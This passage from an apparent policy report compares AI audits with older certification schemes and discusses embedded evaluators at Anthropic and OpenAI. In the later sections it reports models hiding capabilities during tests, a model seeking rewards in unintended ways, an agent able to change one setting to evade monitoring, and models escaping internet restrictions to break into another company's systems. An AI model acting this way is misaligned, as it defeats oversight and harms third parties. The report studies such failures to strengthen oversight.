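| Who decides | The committee that also approves new certificates | Each browser maker, for its own software |
| What a sanction costs them | Possible lawsuits, diplomatic friction, admitting a mistake | Complaints from websites, perhaps some lost users |
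| Do users have a substitute? | They barely need one, since the company keeps trading | Yes, websites can switch authority within minutes |
| Partial sanctions | Requests and orders to correct failures | Rejecting only new certificates, or old ones in stages |

The third condition doesn't fit the Korean record well. Most holders of the voluntary certificate could have lost it without inconveniencing any customers, so concern for the public can't be the main reason none of them did. The vague rules, the loss of annual reviews and the committee's own role in granting certificates are better explanations. In Medicare, by contrast, the lack of a substitute could easily decide the outcome.

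Each condition leads to a prediction that someone could check:

- If it matters who decides and how much discretion they have, Korean withdrawals should become more common now that the government has set fixed criteria. The test is whether certificates are withdrawn after the next few breaches that affect more than 10 million people, especially if they attract less publicity than Coupang's.
- If the sanctioner's own losses matter, certifiers should suspend large clients less often than small ones with equally bad audit reports. A certifier could check this in its own files by comparing clients' fees with its decisions.
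- If substitutes matter, Medicare should end its payments less often to hospitals that have no neighbour within reach than to city hospitals with similar failures. CMS has the inspection records and knows where the hospitals are.
- If partial sanctions help, schemes that have them should punish more of the failures they record.

Partial sanctions can also delay full ones indefinitely. Probation changed little for payment-card assessors, and USDA took more than five years to propose suspending the Texas Department of Agriculture as a certifier. Google, by contrast, published a date for the next step when it imposed partial sanctions. Counting how many partial sanctions lead to full ones when the company doesn't improve would help distinguish steps toward a full sanction from indefinite delays.

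All four conditions favour the browser makers at once, so comparing the browser makers with the Korean scheme can't show which condition matters most. The comparison also relies on famous cases, and authorities that browser makers warned and then forgave are harder to find. The hospital test avoids both problems because the same agency decides every case under the same rules and keeps records of the hospitals it spared.

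## What can an AI audit do today to a company that fails it?

An AI company can hold a certificate for how it manages AI, pay for a bias audit of its hiring software, or let outside evaluators work in its offices. As of December 2026, the only sanction an auditor can impose in any of these cases is to withdraw the certificate, and a company that loses it can still sell its products. The European Union has written a stronger sanction into law, but the rules behind it don't apply yet.

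| Arrangement | Who pays | What the auditor tests | What the public sees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The audited company | How the company manages AI | Whether the certificate is valid | The certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate |
| EU AI Act certificate (from December 2027) | The company that develops the system | Its quality management and technical documents, and the system itself if necessary | Certificate details for most systems | The company can't sell the system in the EU |
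| New York City bias audit | The employer or the software's vendor | How often the software favours each sex and ethnic group | A summary of the results | Nothing for a bad result, fines for a missing audit |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Usually not the company, which provides computing power | Whatever the company gives access to | The evaluators' report, after redactions | Bad publicity |

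### Certificates for managing AI

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses safeguards. An annex lists 38 safeguards, and the company must justify any it leaves out. Certifiers audit against the standard on the same three-year cycle as ISO 9001, with the same rules on suspension. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set extra requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI.

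Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The auditors check that the company assessed the risk of wrong dosage advice, decided what to do about it and followed up. They don't have to test the chatbot's answers. They would record a nonconformity for wrong doses only if the errors showed that the company's process wasn't working.

No suspension or withdrawal of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate appears to be on public record. At the 1.4% annual sanction rate typical of American organic certification, 500 certificates would lead to seven suspensions or withdrawals a year, but certifiers don't have to announce them and no scheme owner counts them. The standard is also new, and a company certified in 2024 won't have its first recertification audit until 2027. ANAB lists eight suspensions of certifiers, none specifically about AI management.

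Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one of these certificates. If its certifier withdrew the certificate, Anthropic could still train and sell Claude, but it would have to stop advertising the certificate and might lose customers whose contracts require one.

### Europe's postponed certificates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone software for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and policing, and AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. Before selling such a system, its developer must show that it meets requirements including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Sometimes the developer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body for medical devices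 when it audited PIP.

Most stand-alone systems will never need one. The Act's Article 43 divides the work as follows:

- Developers of software for hiring, credit assessment, education and most other listed uses assess their own systems.
- Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body if they haven't fully applied official European standards or if no such standards exist. If they have applied them, they may assess their own systems.
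- AI in a product that already needs a notified body, as many medical devices do, goes through the approval process for that product.

The developer chooses and pays the notified body. For biometric systems, the notified body examines the developer's quality management and technical documents, and can see the training data. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it runs its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. Its auditors can therefore examine much more than ISO/IEC 42001 auditors normally do.

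Article 44 also gives notified bodies less room to overlook a failure. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a set deadline. The response has to be proportionate, but the failure doesn't have to be persistent or serious, as it does under the general ISO rules. The notified body must report its decision to the national authority. A developer that needs the certificate can't legally sell the system in the EU without it, and breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

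These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists the assessments among the postponed duties. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the official standards were late. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are in draft, Paul, Weiss reports, so some companies may not yet know whether they will need an assessment.

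No company can therefore have lost the right to sell an AI system by losing one of these certificates. When the rules do apply, there may still be few withdrawals simply because few systems need a certificate. Hiring software, which has caused much of the concern about biased AI, will not need one.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no certificate either. The Commission's AI Office supervises them directly. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to having outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office is a public authority that doesn't depend on winning clients, and it can block a model,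 which no private AI auditor can do. It has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it has no enforcement record to judge.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post the results and tell candidates that it uses the software (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The employer or the software's vendor pays the auditor, who must not have helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

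The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose software scores 0.5 has met the audit requirement once it posts the result. A low ratio might help a rejected candidate sue under other laws, and an employer may drop the software to avoid that. The city can only fine employers for breaking the procedural rules, such as by not having an audit. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation.

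Few employers post audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has nothing to audit, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

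Nearly all the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be that even-handed, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using it, decided the law didn't cover it, or illegally withheld the audit. So the posted audits can't show how biased hiring software is in general.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed employers. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog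 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

In something close to a back-check, the Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. If all 18 were real violations, its catch rate was about 6%, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as a quarter. Some of the 17 may not be violations, because an employer might still show that the law didn't cover its software. Even if only half of them were real, the department would have caught about one violation in ten.

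This measures how well the city spots missing audits. Nobody seems to have re-tested the hiring software to check the auditors' figures. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York City's audit law does not ban discrimination itself.

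### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use much the same internal tools as the company's risk-assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access.

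Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment from inside Anthropic, which supplied only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The article also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR has no fee to lose by being strict, but it would lose much of its ability to assess Anthropic's work if Anthropic ended its access.

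Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact material in agreed categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The first published assessment under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,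 saying the evidence could help competitors move faster.

In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report and its redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, as they do with confidential ISO audits, but they at least know that the missing evidence exists and was important.

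METR has criticised Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since.

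Anthropic then planned to change the text, and METR published its original review alongside a review of the expected revision. Readers can see both the failure and the correction, which they can't do with current payment-card attestations. The result was a better-argued report, but the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on the market and stayed there.

METR also caught a misleading number. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said it might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only somebody who had read both versions could have noticed the difference.

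Critics doubt that METR can do more than notice problems. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the industry. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but the point about authority is hard to dispute. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't send home the examiners its regulator stations there, and the regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business.

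### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a similar promise in September and announced its first "embedded assessors" on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether monitors would notice.
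- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire uses tools that analyse a model's internal workings to help monitor training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

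Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information.

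Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds that one deceives its users. It will have access to at least one such model, and will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, where it can also raise disputes. OpenAI has given that committee the power to delay a model's release, so the committee could act on a bad report. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and isn't obliged to act on the assessors' findings.

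The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second assessment. This is a milder version of the conflict of interest an ISO auditor faces when hoping to keep a client. Transluce's promise to publish refusals is a partial safeguard.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation,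 according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

This could deprive the assessors of some of their best leads. Patients and staff prompt inspections that find serious failures in accredited hospitals, and complaints start many organic investigations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

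OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

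Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A company that might be bought has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have promised to hold back a model if its evaluators object. The companies also have not defined what failing would mean. An evaluator that finds something alarming can publish it, within the redaction rules, and leave regulators, customers and the company's own leaders to react.

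### Laws that would add a power to block

California and New York already require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, GLACIS reports. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. A developer that breaks either law risks a fine, but one that accurately discloses a serious danger may still have complied.

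Anthropic had supported this approach because, Amodei explains, it feared that laws written too early would produce pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. In June 2026 he called for further requirements, including mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

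Under that proposal, the developer would still choose its evaluator. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding. This could reduce the conflict of interest if the money doesn't come from the company under review.

A government evaluator would avoid the problem of companies choosing their own auditors but could still lack power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, to evaluate advanced models before their release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The institute also questioned the plan to build a new industry of private assessors, arguing that with only about five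 leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Under such a law, the findings of embedded evaluators could lead someone other than the company to impose a sanction before a dangerous model existed.

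Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by hindering competitors. Anthropic could certainly afford compliance more easily than a start-up could. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt most small firms, but a waiting period could still protect the leading companies from a rival that was catching up quickly.

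Other critics question how much the voluntary steps achieve in the meantime. Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during it. No evaluator ordered the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

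According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to set out by 15 December how governments could fund such evaluators and secure their access and independence.

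## Does the record of older schemes carry over to AI?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The promises are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Such audits have almost no track record, so a forecast has to start from older schemes. The argument for expecting little from them has three premises and a conclusion:

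1. In the older schemes, organisations usually chose and paid their auditors, auditors saw only a sample of the work, and whoever could impose a sanction stood to lose by doing so.
2. For these reasons, auditors missed or passed over many failures, and few organisations lost their certificates.
3. AI audits work the same way.
4. So AI audits will miss many failures too, and companies will rarely suffer for the ones that auditors find.

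### How alike were the older schemes?

| Scheme | Who pays | Can an auditor measure compliance? | Organisations | What a sanction costs the sanctioner | How major failures came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US organic | The farm or trader | Partly, since laboratories can find residues but most checks rely on records | 47,566 (January 2025) | A lost fee, an appeal | Residue tests, complaints, foreign governments |
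| ISO management systems | The firm | Poorly, since auditors judge whether a system works | More than a million (ISO 9001) | A lost fee, admitting a mistake | Customers' complaints and, in PIP's similar scheme, ruptured implants |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | The merchant | Fairly well, with 252 detailed requirements in the old version | Not published for merchants | Lost card business | Thieves used the stolen numbers |
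| Korean ISMS-P | The company | Partly, through specific security controls | 263 (December 2025) | Lawsuits, diplomatic friction, the end of yearly reviews | Data leaks |
| Audits of leading AI developers | The developer, though evaluators working inside companies usually take no fee | Model behaviour is testable, but nobody has agreed a pass mark | Six have promised to hire an auditor | Auditors can't impose one, and a harsh report may cost them access | Outside tests, evaluators' reports, an attack on another company |

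In all four older schemes, the audited organisation paid for its audit, but the schemes differed in most other ways. Those differences show that two popular explanations for missed failures, vague standards and advance notice, are incomplete. Payment-card security had the most precise standard, yet thieves broke into companies that had recently passed. Hospital certifiers arrived unannounced, yet they found serious failures at only about one in eight of the hospitals where state inspectors did.

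The last column probably makes auditors look worse than they were, because failures that auditors catch early rarely make the news. The schemes are also not a random sample. They attracted attention by publishing figures or having a scandal, and a scheme that works well may have done neither.

### What caused the poor record?

The strongest evidence concerns how auditors are paid. In Gujarat, false passes fell by about 80% after a reform that, among other changes, stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

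A lack of independence doesn't explain every missed problem. Gujarat's auditors still missed at least one violation in seven after the reform, and state hospital inspectors, who don't depend on hospitals' fees, overlook problems too. Some misses come from limited time and skill, and AI evaluators who take no money from developers will also have those limits.

The reasons sanctions are rare are less certain. The contrast between browser makers and the Korean committee rests on a few well-known cases, and nobody has rechecked organic farms or ISO-certified firms thoroughly enough to show how many were failing badly.

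### Which AI audits share these features?

The record of older schemes should carry over almost unchanged to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because the audits follow the same general rulebook as those for ISO 9001.

The audits promised to the White House share the most important feature of the older schemes, which is that each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the underlying accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the five commitments that the White House dated in December do lack these definitions.

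State laws mostly follow the same pattern. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists those that have passed. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor for a yearly audit. California will let evaluators earn a state designation but won't require developers to use them. Connecticut is piloting a scheme in which the state chooses up to five evaluators.

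The argument only partly applies to evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because most take no fee but depend on the company for access. Much other AI auditing has been proposed but not carried out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Over 66% were concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor.

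*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, provides the nearest thing to an action rate for AI. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Judged by the developers' own safety frameworks, 211 findings described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

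That leaves 14% with a documented response, which is a minimum because the researchers counted a fix only if the company announced it and linked it to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form, but only one case involved binding action. That is about 0.5% of the hazards, whereas 6% to 10% of American organic operations with a recorded failure appear to lose their certificates. The gap doesn't prove that AI regulators are more timid, because for most of the period they had few binding rules to apply.

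### What makes AI easier to audit

A developer can give two evaluators the same version of a model. That removes the biggest weakness of the hospital back-checks, the time between the two visits, and costs far less than sending a second team to a factory.

Two evaluators can also estimate how many problems they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 safety problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first evaluator found 10 of the second's 15, or 67%. If that rate holds for all problems, the total is about 20/0.67, or 30. The evaluators found 25 different problems between them, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It works only if the problems one evaluator finds are no more likely than others to be found by the second.

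There are also few companies to watch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a single exercise that examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR is a small nonprofit, yet it covered four of the six companies that have now promised audits. Rechecking a similar share of American organic operations would take tens of thousands of visits.

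With so few companies, however, counts of sanctions are almost uninformative. If six companies were suspended at the 1.4% annual rate of American organic certification, there would be about one suspension every 12 years and a 66% chance of none in the first five. Anyone judging AI audits before the 2030s will need to look at the auditors' findings and the companies' responses instead.

### What makes AI harder to audit

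AI models change faster than farms or factories. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so an annual audit that tested one version would miss five of the year's six releases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months, which would still miss four if each assessment tested one version. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

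Companies that passed a payment-card assessment often fell out of compliance before the next one, even though they were supposed to stay the same. AI developers change their products on purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and others, warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes automatically downgrading a certificate when the model or its safeguards change materially, but concedes that auditors have no agreed definition of a material change. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm the few qualified auditors, but if only a new model name triggered a review, a developer could make large changes without one.

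Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models hid dangerous capabilities during evaluations. It also describes "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic found to seek rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, although it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated cyberattack.

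PIP's staff deceived TÜV Rheinland too, but they needed time to prepare for each visit, whereas a model that recognises a test can adjust its behaviour without advance warning. This also reduces the benefit of being able to retest models cheaply. If a model behaves well in every test that it recognises, ten evaluators with similar tests will all pass it, and the estimate from two overlapping lists will be that they missed almost nothing. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using records of the model's ordinary work, which usually only the developer can provide.

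The most basic obstacle may be that AI audits have no pass mark, since a catch rate is meaningless until someone defines failure. For now, auditors can check whether a company keeps its own promises, but a company that promises little is easy to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

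A better standard would not be enough, because someone has to turn it into tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

A regulator may hesitate to act against an AI company that hospitals, banks and government departments depend on, as Medicare may hesitate to stop paying a town's only hospital. The problem is less extreme for AI because customers can often switch to a competitor's model, though not always quickly, and a regulator can block a new version while older ones stay on sale. Google did something similar when it rejected Entrust's new certificates but kept accepting existing ones. However, blocking a release does not stop the developer from continuing to use the model internally.

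### Predictions that someone could check

The record of older schemes supports conditional forecasts. Each row of the table gives a condition, what should follow if it holds, and the evidence that would count against the forecast.

| If | Then expect | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hire their own auditors, who mostly review policies and records | Most findings will be procedural, as in organic farming | More than half of published findings concern harmful model behaviour or a safeguard that didn't work |
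| Whoever imposes a sanction loses by it | Sanctions will fall mainly on small companies | Large companies lose certificates as often as small ones with comparable findings |
| Auditors come by appointment and test mainly models due for release | Incidents, leaks or employees will reveal most major failures | Auditors are first to report at least half of them, before any harm |
| Nobody can block a model because of an audit finding | Companies will document a response to few serious findings | The share rises from 14% to more than 50% in a recount by the Belfer Center's method |
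| Developers choose their auditors | A developer's own auditor will report fewer failures than an assigned one with the same model and access | Both report about the same number |

A 2026 incident provides some early evidence on the forecast about incidents. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside evaluators arrived only afterwards, when METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating instead of the planned two. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

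An earlier visit suggests the opposite. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. An agent could change a single setting so that its activity was mislabelled and bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR found this substantive flaw before it caused any known harm. The result fits the table, because METR was attacking a live system rather than reviewing policies for a fee. One case on each side is too little evidence to settle the question, but the two cases show what kinds of findings to count.

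The forecast about small companies should be treated with caution, because small companies may actually have worse controls. If the Korean committee withdraws Coupang's certificate, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because the sanction would follow a national scandal rather than a routine audit.

If AI audits produced mostly procedural findings, those findings would be as ambiguous as they are in organic farming. The last row of the table avoids this problem because both auditors examine the same model. It is also the quickest to test. A developer, a government institute or a foundation could pay for a second evaluation of a few models next year and publish both sets of findings.

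### Who should choose and pay the auditors?

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to pay into a common fund. An administrator separate from both the developers and the evaluators would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own.

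The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for this kind of arrangement, but it assigned auditors to plants at random. Under the proposal, evaluators would bid for work and a committee would choose among them, with rotation or competition where several qualified. The committee would match evaluators to tasks, since an expert on biological weapons can't assess a monitoring system. But a committee can develop favourites, and companies can lobby it. Where several evaluators are qualified, drawing lots would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

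The other precedents show that a law can make an industry pay for scrutiny, but they don't test whether a common fund makes private auditors stricter. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies and is funded by compulsory fees from those companies. The fees keep the inspectors independent, but listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products, but the agency is a public regulator that can refuse approval.

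Brundage and colleagues also want audited companies to stop paying their auditors directly. They mention insurers, regulators' funds and an industry levy as alternatives, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well each works. They called for progress by the end of 2026. The White House accord has instead extended direct payment to six companies.

Limits on an auditor's dependence on one client would be hard to apply to AI. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies, and equally for each, would get 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that auditors may need other kinds of work. Consulting for the same clients would increase the auditor's dependence on them. Enron,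 the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

There is also a political objection to assigning auditors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned with AI risk. Whoever assigns evaluators decides which ties disqualify them, and could use that power to exclude the strictest ones. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

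### Who would check the auditors?

Both proposals include checks on the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's credentials. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing a mix of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that prompted credible complaints. They also propose a reserve for repeat evaluations that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

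Back-checks are the remedy with the most support from the older schemes. They revealed Gujarat's false passes and the failures that hospital certifiers missed, and in Italy Accredia preferred visiting certified firms to watching audits. But for two decades CMS reported disparity rates above an acceptable level and kept renewing its approval of certifiers. Brundage and colleagues report that the PCAOB's inspections have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes. Back-checks measure the problem reliably, but someone has to act on the results.

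The main objections to using a second team are cost and secrecy. The second team needs the same access to sensitive systems as the first, which doubles the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent evaluation of advanced AI. Most of the organisations that could do the work would also know one another well. Several of the proposal's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would both carry out audits and be audited.

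### Permanent evaluators and surprise visits

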